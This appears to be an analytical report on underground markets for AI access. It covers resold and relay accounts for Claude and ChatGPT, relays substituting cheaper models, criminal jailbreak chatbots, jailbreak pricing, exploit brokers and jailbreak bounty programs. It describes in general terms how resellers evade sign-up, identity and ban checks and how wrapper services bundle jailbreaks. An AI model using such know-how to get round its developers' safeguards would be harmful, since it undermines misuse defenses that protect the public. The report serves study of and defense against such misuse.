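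The AI fees for 24 of the 28 scans in the November campaign came to $75.77, or about two-hundredths of a cent per unexpired card. This leaves out the other four scans, any other use of AI, and the attacker's time and other expenses. It is also a cost of theft, from which we can infer little about what a shop would charge. But the campaign yielded enough cards with security codes in nine days to equal 41% of all the online card details that BriansClub listed in four years. If cards from many such thefts reach the shops, online card details will no longer be scarce and their price should fall. Someone who saw only the price could easily attribute the fall to the banks' defenses.

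Other changes could hide this effect. Criminals are also looking for ways to make stolen cards work on their own phones, according to 15min's *Tyrimas*, a Lithuanian article about a study by the security company Nord Security. If this helps charges go through, each card becomes more valuable. The price might then stay the same even though cards had become easier to steal and use.

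## Resold accounts and access to AI models

Criminals use some stolen cards to buy accounts with AI companies, and resellers then sell access to those accounts. Most of the resellers' customers want American models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, either below the official price or in a country where the companies do not offer them. Resellers often charge a tenth of the official price or less. Such low prices suggest that AI companies have weak control over free credits and shared subscriptions, but are little evidence of how easily someone can misuse a model.

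### What resellers sell

Resellers offer access in five main forms, and each price depends on a different defense:

| Good | What the buyer gets | Main defense | Effect of a better defense on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | Use of a real customer's account | Detecting hijacked accounts | Falls |
| Bulk-registered account | A new account, often with free credit | Sign-up checks | Rises |
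| Identity-verified account | An account that has passed a photo ID check | The ID check | Rises |
| Shared subscription | Part of a plan meant for one person | Detecting shared use | Rises |
| Relay access | Usage billed by amount | Depends on the relay's accounts | Usually rises |

A stolen login, like a stolen card, is worth only what a thief can use before someone notices. Thieves usually take a session token, which keeps a customer logged in, or an API key, which lets the customer's software send requests to a model. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes victims who received bills of $25,000 and nearly $1 million for usage they had not authorized. A spending cap would make a stolen key less valuable without affecting the price of a newly registered account.

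Prices for individual accounts are scarce and unreliable. Okta, a company that sells login software, found a seller asking $40 for a "created" account with an AI video service, supposedly less likely to be shut down than a hacked one. The seller had a history of cheating customers, so the $40 is weak evidence of what such an account is worth. For identity-verified accounts, the nearest comparison is the price of iris scans. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that scans taken from people in Cambodia and Kenya, for registration with the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, sold for under $30.

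Relay services advertise their prices, so there is much more evidence about them. A customer pays in advance and sends requests to the relay's server, which forwards them to the AI company and returns the answers. Lenhard (2026) reports in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* that many relays use pools of dozens or hundreds of accounts bought from merchants. A relay's price therefore reflects a mixture of accounts, and the customer cannot see which kind of account handled a request.

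### Discounts in 2026

AI companies charge API customers by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Qian reports that Chinese relays usually sold $1 worth of Claude tokens for 1 yuan in spring 2026, and puts the discount at 70–90%. At about seven yuan to the dollar, buyers who got the usual rate paid about 14% of the official price. Others paid 10% or less.

In June, Lenhard ranked 49 relays and found median discounts of 94–98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 worth of Claude usage for 425 yuan, or 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage, which is just under 2% of the official price. Lenhard mistakenly describes this as $0.13 of usage per dollar spent.

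Chinese relays also advertised Claude at 7% of the official price, according to China News Weekly's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article on whether the business is ending. Some competitors charged as little as 3% by selling the free credit on accounts they expected to last only a day. Okta examined an English-language service that charged 5–15%, depending on the model, and had 872 active users. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, August 2026) describes brokers who buy unused credits from startups and resell them. One broker offered a founder access at 40–50% below list price.

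| Published | Source | What was for sale | Share of official price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Qian | Claude through Chinese relays | 10–30% |
| June 2026 | China News Weekly | Claude in relay advertisements | 3–7% |
| June 2026 | Lenhard | Ten cheapest of 49 relays | 2–6% |
| July 2026 | Okta | Claude through one relay | 5–15% |
| August 2026 | Lenhard | Access offered to a startup founder | 50–60% |

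The prices in the table were measured in different ways, so they don't show a trend over time. The June figures come from eye-catching advertisements and the cheapest relays in a ranking, while Qian describes what buyers usually paid. Kirk repeated the range of 70–90% in September, but Kirk works for Okta, which had published the same range in July, so this is not independent evidence that prices held steady.

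Relays also advertise prices that are easy to misread. They quote a "multiplier", the share of the official price that they deduct from a customer's balance. With a multiplier of 0.1, using tokens officially priced at $1 reduces the balance by 10 cents. If the relay also sells each dollar of balance for 50 cents, the customer pays 5% of the official price. A researcher who recorded only multipliers would miss changes in the price of the balance.

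A relay's discount also changes when the official price does. If Anthropic halved its prices and a relay kept its own, the relay's price would rise from 10% to 20% of the official price. Measured that way, resold access would look twice as expensive, although buyers paid the same amount and no defense had improved. A price series should therefore record the amount paid as well as the discount.

### What makes access cheap

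A relay's price depends on what its accounts cost and how much usage they provide:

relative price ≈ (cost of an account ÷ official value of the usage it provides) + markup

Very different sources of access can produce the same discount. In this table, the account costs in the first two rows and the usage in the third are invented:

| Source | Cost to the reseller | Official value of the usage | Relative cost |
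|---|---|---|---|
| New account with a small free credit | $0.50 | $5 | 10% |
| New cloud account with a large free credit | $10 | $100 | 10% |
| Monthly subscription shared by many users | $200 | $2,000 | 10% |

Anthropic gave new API accounts $5 in free credit, according to Qian. A relay that charges 10% of the official price can earn only 50 cents from that credit, so registering accounts to get it is unprofitable if each account costs more than 50 cents. SMS verification with an American number costs 26 cents on average, which would leave some room for profit.

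A sign-up check that adds $1 to the cost of an account would protect a $5 credit but not a $100 one, because at 10% of the official price, the credits resell for $0.50 and $10. In July 2026, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offered new customers $100 in credit, plus another $100 for completing certain tasks. The relay that Okta examined openly attributed its low prices to such credits. Cloud and AI companies also offer startups much larger credits, up to $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic, though startups have to apply for them.

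Other free usage requires no credit. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbots and trial offers into general-purpose access to AI models. Of these, 93% were created in 2026. One used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to help people write software. The projects reached free models in 1,588 ways, but only 19% of these involved choosing or switching between accounts. Better sign-up checks would therefore affect only part of this supply.

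Subscriptions are also cheap because Anthropic's $200 monthly plan allows usage that would cost far more if paid for by the token, and resellers divide such plans among many people. One relay operator told China News Weekly that a single account had served dozens of users in a day. If Anthropic halved the plan's allowance, the reseller's cost per token would double, even if Anthropic were no better at detecting sharing.

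In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. *Claude封号简史* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese-language history of Claude account bans, estimates this revenue at $1.65–2.31 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, so the share that came from resellers is unknown.

Accounts bought with stolen cards cost resellers very little, and some resellers pay with their own cards and then reverse the charge. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from fraud. The operator who spoke to China News Weekly thought that a cost below 10% of the official price usually meant illicit supply. But illicit supply includes mass registration as well as stolen cards, so a price below the threshold would not show whether the sign-up check or the payment check had failed.

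A relay could also sell access below cost if it made money by selling logs of its customers' requests and the model's answers. It can read both, and records of a good model solving programming problems are useful for training other models. If $1 of usage at the official price cost the relay 10 cents and it could sell the logs for 5 cents, it would break even by charging 5% of the official price. Qian reports that Chinese developers describe log sales as the main source of profit, but could not verify this. China's Ministry of State Security has also warned that some relays sell customers' data to AI developers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of Qian's article, cautions that the article relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

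Competition has also lowered prices. Opening a relay costs only 2,000–5,000 yuan ($290–710), according to another estimate in China News Weekly. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Tech Planet's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on relay profits, describes a price war that drove small operators out of business. It also reports that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun promised to subsidize a new relay by at least 100,000 yuan a day. Prices could therefore fall sharply without any AI company's defenses becoming weaker.

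### Paying for one model and getting another

A relay can also cut its costs by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. If it charges 10% of the expensive model's official price but uses a model whose official price is a tenth as high, the customer gets no discount.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers. They tested three in depth. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through the official API, but about 37% through the unofficial services. Qian overstates the testing by describing it as an audit of all 17.

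Lower scores could result from technical faults rather than a substituted model, so Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns in the answers that distinguish one model from another. Of the 24 model offerings they tested this way, 11 failed and another three differed substantially from the official versions. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time they finished writing, so some customers may have lost their prepaid balances.

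The most detailed comparison of price and quality is Wu, Zhao and colleagues' *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026). In this November study, the researchers tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They first compared each relay's prices with the official ones for four items, which were the input tokens and output tokens of each model:

average relative price = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) ÷ 4

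Each r is the relay's price divided by the official price. Wu and colleagues classified a relay as low-price if its average r was below 0.95. Relays with the same average can charge very different prices for individual models. A relay that charges 10% of the official price for Claude and the full price for GPT averages 0.55, the same as one that charges 55% for both.

The researchers then asked the relays and the official APIs the same questions. Seven of the ten low-price relays were flagged for at least one model because their accuracy differed enough from the official API's, compared with two of the ten others. If price and quality were unrelated, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Some cheap relays did well. One answered every Claude question correctly, as the official API did, but another answered only 41%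 correctly.

A single test was not always enough. When Wu and colleagues repeated their measurements 11–18 days later for 35 combinations of relay and model, seven gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, and some relays may have switched models.

Customers can also pay more than the advertised rate when relays overcount tokens. For identical requests, five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. Suppose a relay charges 10% of the official price and a request contains 10,000 input tokens. If the relay bills for 4,200 extra tokens, the customer pays 14% of the official price for the input, and if it bills for 60,000, the customer pays 70%. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six services and confirmed that one charged for the extra tokens.

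These results may not apply to the relays with the largest discounts. Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, which excluded many of the relays that serve China. But the results show why an effective price for AI access has to account for the model delivered and the tokens billed, as well as whether the service works.

### Higher prices for ChatGPT in Russia

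In spring 2026, Russian resellers reportedly raised their prices for ChatGPT subscriptions severalfold after OpenAI began checking more carefully for shared accounts. OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia, so resellers had been buying team subscriptions and selling each seat separately. *The Game is Over*, a regional news article from www1.ru, also reports that the mass resale of accounts almost stopped. An AI consultant quoted in the article said OpenAI was checking logins, payment cards and locations more closely.

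Under the cost model, a reseller's costs rise when accounts are blocked sooner. Suppose that a place in a team subscription costs a reseller $10 and lasts 30 days before OpenAI blocks it. Giving one customer continuous access then costs the reseller about 33 cents a day. If better detection cuts the average life to 10 days, the cost triples to $1 a day. Unlike Twitter's one-time suspension of accounts in 2013, OpenAI's checks reportedly continued, so replacement accounts were also at risk of being blocked.

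The reported fall in sales also makes a surge in demand an unlikely cause. But the evidence is weak, because the article relies on the Telegram channel Baza and gives no prices. There seems to be no stronger public source. Without a starting price, an increase of "several times" is hard to interpret. If a subscription had sold for 20% of the official price, its price could have tripled and still been below the official one.

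Problems with payment or delivery could also have contributed. Resellers needed foreign cards and sold mostly through Telegram, and Russian authorities had reportedly been making it harder for new users to join Telegram since the previous autumn. Comparing prices across products and countries would help separate these causes. If OpenAI's checks were responsible, ChatGPT should also have become more expensive in other countries that depend on resellers, while the price of Claude in Russia should have changed much less.

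### Identity checks for Claude

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie on April 14, 2026, according to Diandian's *Betrayal of trust under IPO pressure?* (2026). Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that the company required this only "for a few use cases", which it did not specify.

There seem to be no comparable resale prices from before that date, but the figures published afterward show that the checks did not make access expensive. Qian's 10–30% and the 3–7% in June's advertisements describe different offers, so the difference between them does not show that Claude became easier to obtain. Even if prices did fall, the price war among relays could explain it.

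A selective identity check would probably not raise prices by much. Suppose Anthropic asks 5% of a merchant's accounts for identification and the merchant abandons those accounts. The merchant must then create 100 accounts to have 95 usable ones, so each usable account costs about 5% more. If the company asked half of the accounts, the cost would double. A check applied to a small share of accounts could therefore stop all of them and barely change the price.

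Many relays could also avoid these checks. A relay that gets Claude through a cloud company's free credits depends on that company's sign-up process. By October, some resellers had started setting up companies outside China to sign business contracts with Anthropic or AWS, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). If such contracts replace free credits as the main source of access, the largest discounts should disappear, because resellers will have to pay for what they use.

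Anthropic also made other changes around the same time, which makes the effect of the identity checks harder to isolate. In September 2025 it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. A year later, Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* reported a wave of Claude bans involving AWS and Microsoft in China. One account registered in Singapore was reportedly identified through a Chinese holiday schedule that made a Sunday a working day.

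Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to Yuan. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans (3.5%) and won 42,000 of the appeals. So few appeals would make sense if most of the accounts were disposable, although some real users probably didn't appeal either. Without knowing how long the accounts lasted, we cannot tell from these figures whether Anthropic stopped resellers early or banned their accounts after the credit was used up.

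The best test would compare the prices the same sellers charged for Claude accounts that had and had not passed an identity check, before and after April 14. If the checks mattered, the price gap should have widened. Prices for other AI companies' accounts would show whether the whole market had changed.

### Ordinary customers and dangerous ones

Most people who buy resold access seem to want the same things as ordinary customers. Qian describes professors, students, software developers and hobbyists in China who can't get the official service there and are often short of money. According to Lenhard, buyers mainly want to save money, get around regional restrictions, or carry out distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers.

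Distillation breaks the AI companies' rules, but the individual requests can look harmless. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using around 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. A buyer like this needs many accounts and good answers, but does not need the model to answer dangerous questions, such as how to make a weapon.

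The price of resold access therefore depends mainly on demand for ordinary work. If Anthropic made Claude much better or much worse at refusing dangerous requests, a programmer would pay the same as before and the market price would hardly change. Someone who wants dangerous help may be able to buy cheap access, but still has to get the model to comply, which may require a separate jailbreak.

Relays weaken one important defense against misuse. An AI company can ban the account that sent a dangerous request, but the person behind the request can continue through another of the relay's accounts. The relay spreads the cost of replacing the banned account over all its customers. If one request in 10,000 leads to a ban and each banned account costs $10 to replace, the relay's costs rise by only a tenth of a cent per request. Prices could then stay low even if the company banned every account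 that sent a flagged request.

However, the relay operator can read the requests and may not want to lose accounts to a dangerous customer. The customer also has to trust a stranger with a record of what may be a crime. A price list leaves out these deterrents to misuse.

The link between price and misuse weakens further when relays substitute another model for the one they advertise. When Zhang and colleagues tested safety, some unofficial services scored lower for harmfulness than the official models, while others scored nearly twice as high. A harmful answer from a relay may therefore be no evidence of how well the advertised model is safeguarded.

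### The cost of an account that lasts

A more useful series would record how much buyers pay for each day that an account survives:

price per surviving day = total paid for a sample of accounts ÷ total days the accounts remained usable

How long an account survives varies widely. Yuan mentions users who lost new Claude accounts within a minute, and a Chinese user who kept one for more than a year before Anthropic banned it, apparently because its system had classified the user as under 18. Two accounts with the same listed price could therefore have very different effective prices. The series should also record how much usage each account provided, since an account with a small allowance may survive for months without being worth much.

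To measure defenses against misuse, researchers would need to record survival separately for accounts in ordinary use and accounts that had sent requests the company should flag. They would also need to distinguish accounts by the checks they had passed. The following figures are invented:

| | No identity check | Identity-verified |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the account | $2 | $30 |
| Average life in ordinary use | 4 days | 100 days |
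| Price per day in ordinary use | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Average life after flagged misuse | 12 hours | 1 day |
| Price per day after flagged misuse | $4 | $30 |

In this example, the verified account is a better buy for a programmer because it lasts much longer. For someone whose requests trigger the company's misuse detection, it costs more than seven times as much per day. If the company ignored flagged misuse, the listed prices would be the same, but the figures in the last row would fall to $0.50 and $0.30.

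As in the Twitter and Google studies, researchers would need the company's cooperation to collect this data properly. They could buy accounts from several resellers, use some for ordinary tasks and send a fixed set of test requests from the others. The company could then look up how each account was registered and paid for, which would show whether the seller used free credits, stolen cards or a shared subscription.

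Relays would need a different test, since their customers never see an individual account. An AI company could send recognizable test requests through a relay and identify the accounts that delivered them. It could then measure how long those accounts lasted and check whether the relay kept serving the customer after the company banned the accounts. If the relay moved the customer to another account at the same price, the ban would not have raised the customer's costs.

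## Jailbreaks for sale and jailbreak bounties

The price of a working jailbreak would measure an AI model's safeguards more directly than the price of resold access, but there seems to be no public record of what jailbreaks sell for. Criminals mostly advertise subscriptions to chatbots that supposedly refuse nothing, and the price of a subscription depends on much more than how hard a model is to jailbreak.

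### Criminal chatbots in 2023

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums. They found 14 chatbot services that offered to write malware, phishing emails or scam websites. Eight charged a monthly fee, from about $65 to $199. The researchers tried to get a copy of each service, and these are some of the results:

| Service | Advertised price | What the researchers found |
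|---|---|---|
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | They paid and received nothing |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | They paid and received nothing |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | They paid and received nothing |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | It used an older OpenAI model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 once | It used an older OpenAI model |

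Most of these services were wrappers, which passed the customer's requests to someone else's model, often together with a jailbreak. Others ran "uncensored" models, which have no safeguards to get around. A subscription bundled a model, an interface and sometimes a jailbreak. BadGPT cost $30 a month more than XXXGPT although both relied on GPT-3.5, so OpenAI's protection of the model cannot explain the difference.

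The researchers placed ten orders, of which seven succeeded and three got them nothing. At that rate, a $90 subscription effectively costs about $129, though ten orders are too few for a reliable estimate.

WormGPT's two known cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in less than two months. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence of how profitable such services can be. The payments show that people were willing to pay, but not that a working jailbreak was worth that much, because the researchers paid WormGPT and got nothing, and other customers reported the same. The payments are also hard to match to the advertised price. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged $992, which could be for longer subscriptions, but the 57 Ether payments averaged only $27.

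By March 2024, four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three of the others had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they depended on, not because safeguards had improved. Since 24 of the 25 original listings were still online, a program that collected advertised prices would have kept recording subscription prices for services that no longer existed.

### Criminal chatbots in 2026

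The cheapest memberships now cost a few dozen dollars and the most elaborate systems cost thousands, according to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) by the security company Rapid7. Rapid7 warns that these prices are volatile because of takedowns, fraud and rebranding, as well as changes in demand. The creator of WormGPT closed it in August 2023, but other sellers still use the name. Their versions share no code with the original and are often wrappers around commercial models such as Grok, so tracking the price of "WormGPT" over time would mix unrelated products.

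Even the old prices are uncertain. Rapid7 says FraudGPT cost a few hundred dollars a month when it appeared in mid-2023, while Lin and colleagues recorded about €90.

By contrast, *Weaponized AI* (2026), from the security company Trellix, describes sellers of AI tools as increasingly sophisticated and commercially mature. This description and Rapid7's could both be accurate, since a seller can offer subscriptions and customer support for a product that disappears within months. But a price can be stable only if the product stays the same, and Rapid7's examples suggest that few products do.

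Criminals also get jailbreaks without buying them. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum threads in which members exchange prompts and advice on getting around safeguards. Since January 2026, Sophos has also seen more advertisements seeking to hire AI specialists, including "prompt engineers". Hiring a person makes sense if a given jailbreak may soon stop working. Their pay might be a better measure of safeguards than the price of a chatbot, because a model that is harder to jailbreak should take more of their time, but nobody seems to have collected data on it.

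### Why jailbreaks are hard to sell

Someone who sells a fake account must make another for the next customer, but a jailbreak can be copied for free. Its first buyer can pass it on to friends, post it on a forum or undercut the seller.

The seller also has trouble proving that a jailbreak works. Once buyers have seen the jailbreak, they no longer need to pay for it, but if they pay first, they may receive nothing. Screenshots are easy to fake. This is one good reason to sell a chatbot instead, because customers can use the jailbreak, even in a free trial, without seeing it.

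Even this protects the seller only partly. Besides the commercial services, Lin and colleagues found 198 free projects on two public websites that host chatbots. Anyone who visited the page could see the jailbreak in 143 of them. Most of the others hid it, but the researchers recovered the prompts of 54 projects.

Suppose that a seller does manage to keep a jailbreak secret. The price must at least recover the cost of finding it:

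lowest sustainable price ≈ cost of finding the jailbreak ÷ number of buyers before it stops working

If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and 200 people buy it before the AI company blocks it, the seller needs $50 from each to break even. That price would double if the company made jailbreaks twice as hard to find or blocked them twice as fast, but also if half as many people wanted one. Demand affects account prices mostly for short periods, but it affects jailbreak prices for as long as the seller has a cost to recover.

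A company that runs its own model can block a jailbreak for every customer at once, which leaves little to sell unless the jailbreak also works on another company's model. Flaws in phones and computers keep some value after the manufacturer fixes them, because owners install updates at different times. Criminals trade in these flaws, although Trend Micro has seen fewer advertisements for them in recent years.

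### Free alternatives

A buyer will not pay more for a jailbreak than it adds to what a free model can already do:

maximum price = value of the jailbroken model's help − value of the best free alternative

Suppose a jailbroken commercial model is worth $500 a month to someone who writes phishing emails, and a free model without safeguards is worth $450. The jailbreak is then worth at most $50 a month to them, however long it took to find. If someone releases a better free model worth $490, that maximum falls to $10, even though the commercial model's safeguards have not changed.

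Free alternatives are easy to find. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on the website Hugging Face in July 2026 with labels such as "uncensored", and people downloaded them over 22 million times in 30 days. These are open-weight models, which anyone can copy, modify and run on their own computer. Not every download is for a crime, and some of the models may still refuse requests. Flashpoint, another security company, reports that running such models locally has reduced criminals' need for underground AI services. On the forums ReliaQuest reviewed, criminals were more interested in jailbreaking mainstream models or using uncensored ones than in branded criminal chatbots.

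The most a buyer would pay for a jailbreak is higher for tasks that free models do badly. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon might pay a great deal if only the best commercial models could provide it. But there would be very few such buyers, and most sellers would have good reason to avoid them. Observable prices therefore come mainly from fraud and simple malware, where free models are good substitutes, and are least useful for measuring the dangers that AI companies' strongest safeguards are meant to prevent.

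### Measuring security by the price of a flaw

Economists and computer scientists studied similar problems in software long before anyone sold jailbreaks. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed rating software by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost of finding and exploiting a flaw in it. Customers could not tell secure products from insecure ones, so companies had little reason to invest in security. A dollar figure would let customers compare products.

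Schechter's method uses rewards to estimate this cost. Suppose a company pays $5,000 for a working flaw in a competitor's product. A criminal could presumably have bought the same flaw for $5,000, so the cost to break the competitor's product is at most $5,000. The company then offers $20,000 for every new flaw in its own product and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than $20,000 should already have claimed the reward, so the company can say that the cost to break its own product is at least $20,000.

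A company that began with such a large reward would overpay for the easy flaws. Schechter therefore suggested starting low and raising the offer over time. A tester who has found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but gets nothing if someone else reports it first. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that this is a kind of auction in which the company is the only buyer and testers compete to sell. If the reward starts at $1,000, rises by $100 a day and resets to $1,000 after each report, a report after five days costs the company $1,500 and one after 60 days costs $7,000. Rising payments would show that flaws are becoming harder to find.

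The cost to break is only one part of the risk. Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, a project that included Schechter, also counted the number of potential attackers. There is some evidence that price affects how many people attack. *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation* (2017), a summary of research on a criminal market, reports that exploits in cheaper packages were more likely to turn up in real attacks than comparable ones in expensive packages. (An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw.)

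Schechter noted that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 only if the attacker cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The cost of finding a jailbreak is easy to spread. A cost of $10,000 is a serious obstacle to a single fraudster, but not to a thousand who pay $10 each.

### What exploit brokers offer

Brokers buy exploits for "zero-days", flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about, and resell them mainly to governments. They used to keep their prices secret. Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* quotes Chaouki Bekrar, founder of the broker Zerodium, as saying that the trade's first rule is to "never discuss prices publicly". But in September 2015, Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to break into iPhones (Fortune, 2015), and two months later it published a full price list.

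Offers have risen a great deal since then. The most expensive are for "zero-click" exploits, which take over a phone without its owner doing anything. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compiled the price lists that were public in early 2026, including that of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, announced much higher offers in 2023, according to SecurityWeek.

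| Date | Broker | iPhone exploit | Android exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million | – |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | – |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | up to $20 million | up to $20 million |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the $1 million offer in 2015 was a special one with a deadline. Reisinger (2016), in *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*, reports that the $1.5 million offer was three times what Zerodium had been paying, which implies a regular price of $500,000. The price therefore rose that year by half if measured from the special offer, or tripled if measured from the regular price.

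### Better phones or richer buyers

Phones may have become several times harder to break into. The best evidence is from September 2019, when Zerodium first offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone ones. According to Security Affairs, the company said that Android's security was improving with each release and that complete exploits had become very hard and time-consuming to develop. At the same time, it cut its price for one type of iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million. Bekrar told 9to5Mac that researchers had "flooded" the market with iPhone exploits and that Zerodium was starting to refuse some of them.

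A general increase in governments' budgets cannot explain why one broker moved the two prices in opposite directions on the same day. But demand for Android exploits in particular could have risen. A representative of Crowdfense told Vice that some important people were switching from Apple to Android phones, which immediately made a good Android exploit more valuable. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the European Union's cybersecurity team, called better Android security only a possible reason for the higher price and also mentioned the release of Android 10.

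Demand clearly drove the largest price increase. Operation Zero raised its top offer from $200,000 to $20 million in one step and attributed this to "high demand on the market". The hundredfold rise does not reflect an equal improvement in phone security. Russia had invaded Ukraine the year before, and the broker said its exploits were for a country outside NATO. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, likewise describes zero-days as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China.

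Better security can raise the price of exploits both by making them harder to find and by giving governments more reason to want them. Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* suggests that governments were paying more for iPhone exploits because they kept running into locked phones.

A broker gets free publicity from advertising a high price, even if nobody ever collects it. Crowdfense said its total budget was $30 million, enough for four iPhone exploits at its top price. Confirmed sales are rare, so *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) gathers them from court records, leaks and journalism. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* explains that middlemen add to the secrecy. The public brokers also see only part of the trade.

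One sale became public because the seller went to prison. Peter Williams, an executive at the American defense contractor Trenchant, signed contracts worth $4 million to sell eight of its hacking tools to Operation Zero, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. The average price of $500,000 per tool was one-fortieth of the broker's top advertised offer. The tools may have been less powerful than a complete phone exploit, and because Williams had stolen them, the price did not have to cover the cost of finding the flaws.

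These problems would be worse for jailbreaks. Even for phone exploits, which have well-known brokers and customers who spend millions, it is difficult to say what prices measure. *Economics of Vulnerabilities*, a 2006 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, expressed doubt that anyone could get useful price data from a market distorted by legal threats.

### Rewards for reporting jailbreaks

Some AI companies pay people to report jailbreaks, which is closer to Schechter's proposal. In 2025, the highest reward that Anthropic and OpenAI each advertised for a universal jailbreak was $25,000. OpenAI, for example, offered this to the first person who could use a single jailbreak to get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous biology questions. Crowdfense's top price for an iPhone exploit is 280 times as high. AI companies choose their own rewards and do not have to outbid governments, so this ratio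 does not measure how hard iPhones are to break compared with AI models.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compared the conditions that companies set. Both authors have reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for AI companies.

| Developer and subject | Top reward | Who can take part | Can finders publish? |
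|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | $25,000 (2025) | Accepted applicants | Only with the company's consent |
| OpenAI, weapons | $25,000 (2025) | Accepted applicants | Only with the company's consent |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Claude Fable 5 | None | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing on the timing |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | None | Programs exclude jailbreaks | – |

In the two paid programs, the company judges submissions by criteria that participants cannot see. Anthropic's unpaid program is more open. It began after a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to shut down access to the model. Companies without a program may not respond at all. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (then called xAI), with evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

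Anthropic has published the results of two early tests. In the first, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype safeguard. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be sold as a product. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company paid out $55,000.

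### What an unclaimed reward shows

Under Schechter's proposal, an unclaimed $25,000 reward would mean that a jailbreak costs at least $25,000 to find. This would be true if everyone could take part, knew they would be paid and had no better use for the jailbreak. None of these conditions holds for the paid programs.

Suppose that a researcher who finds a universal jailbreak has a 40% chance of being paid the $25,000 reward, because someone else may report first or the company may decide that the jailbreak is not universal. The expected payment is then $10,000. If the researcher would want $4,000 for agreeing never to discuss the work, $6,000 is left to cover the search. People who expect the search to cost more than that will not start, so the unclaimed reward is evidence of a cost above roughly $6,000 rather than $25,000.

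The confidentiality terms put some people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite technology forum users who objected that participants in OpenAI's 2026 reward for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 could not discuss their findings or appeal if the company rejected them. One user wrote that the subject was "very much within my areas of interest" but that the agreement was a lot to ask.

Ozment observed that a company offering rewards for flaws will not hear about those that finders would rather exploit themselves, or that criminals value above the reward. Some jailbreakers prefer the attention they get from publishing on social media. A finder can also collect the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals, who can use it until the company fixes it. Ozment suggested withholding part of the payment if attacks appear before the fix, but an AI company would struggle to tell whether a criminal had bought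 a jailbreak or found it independently.

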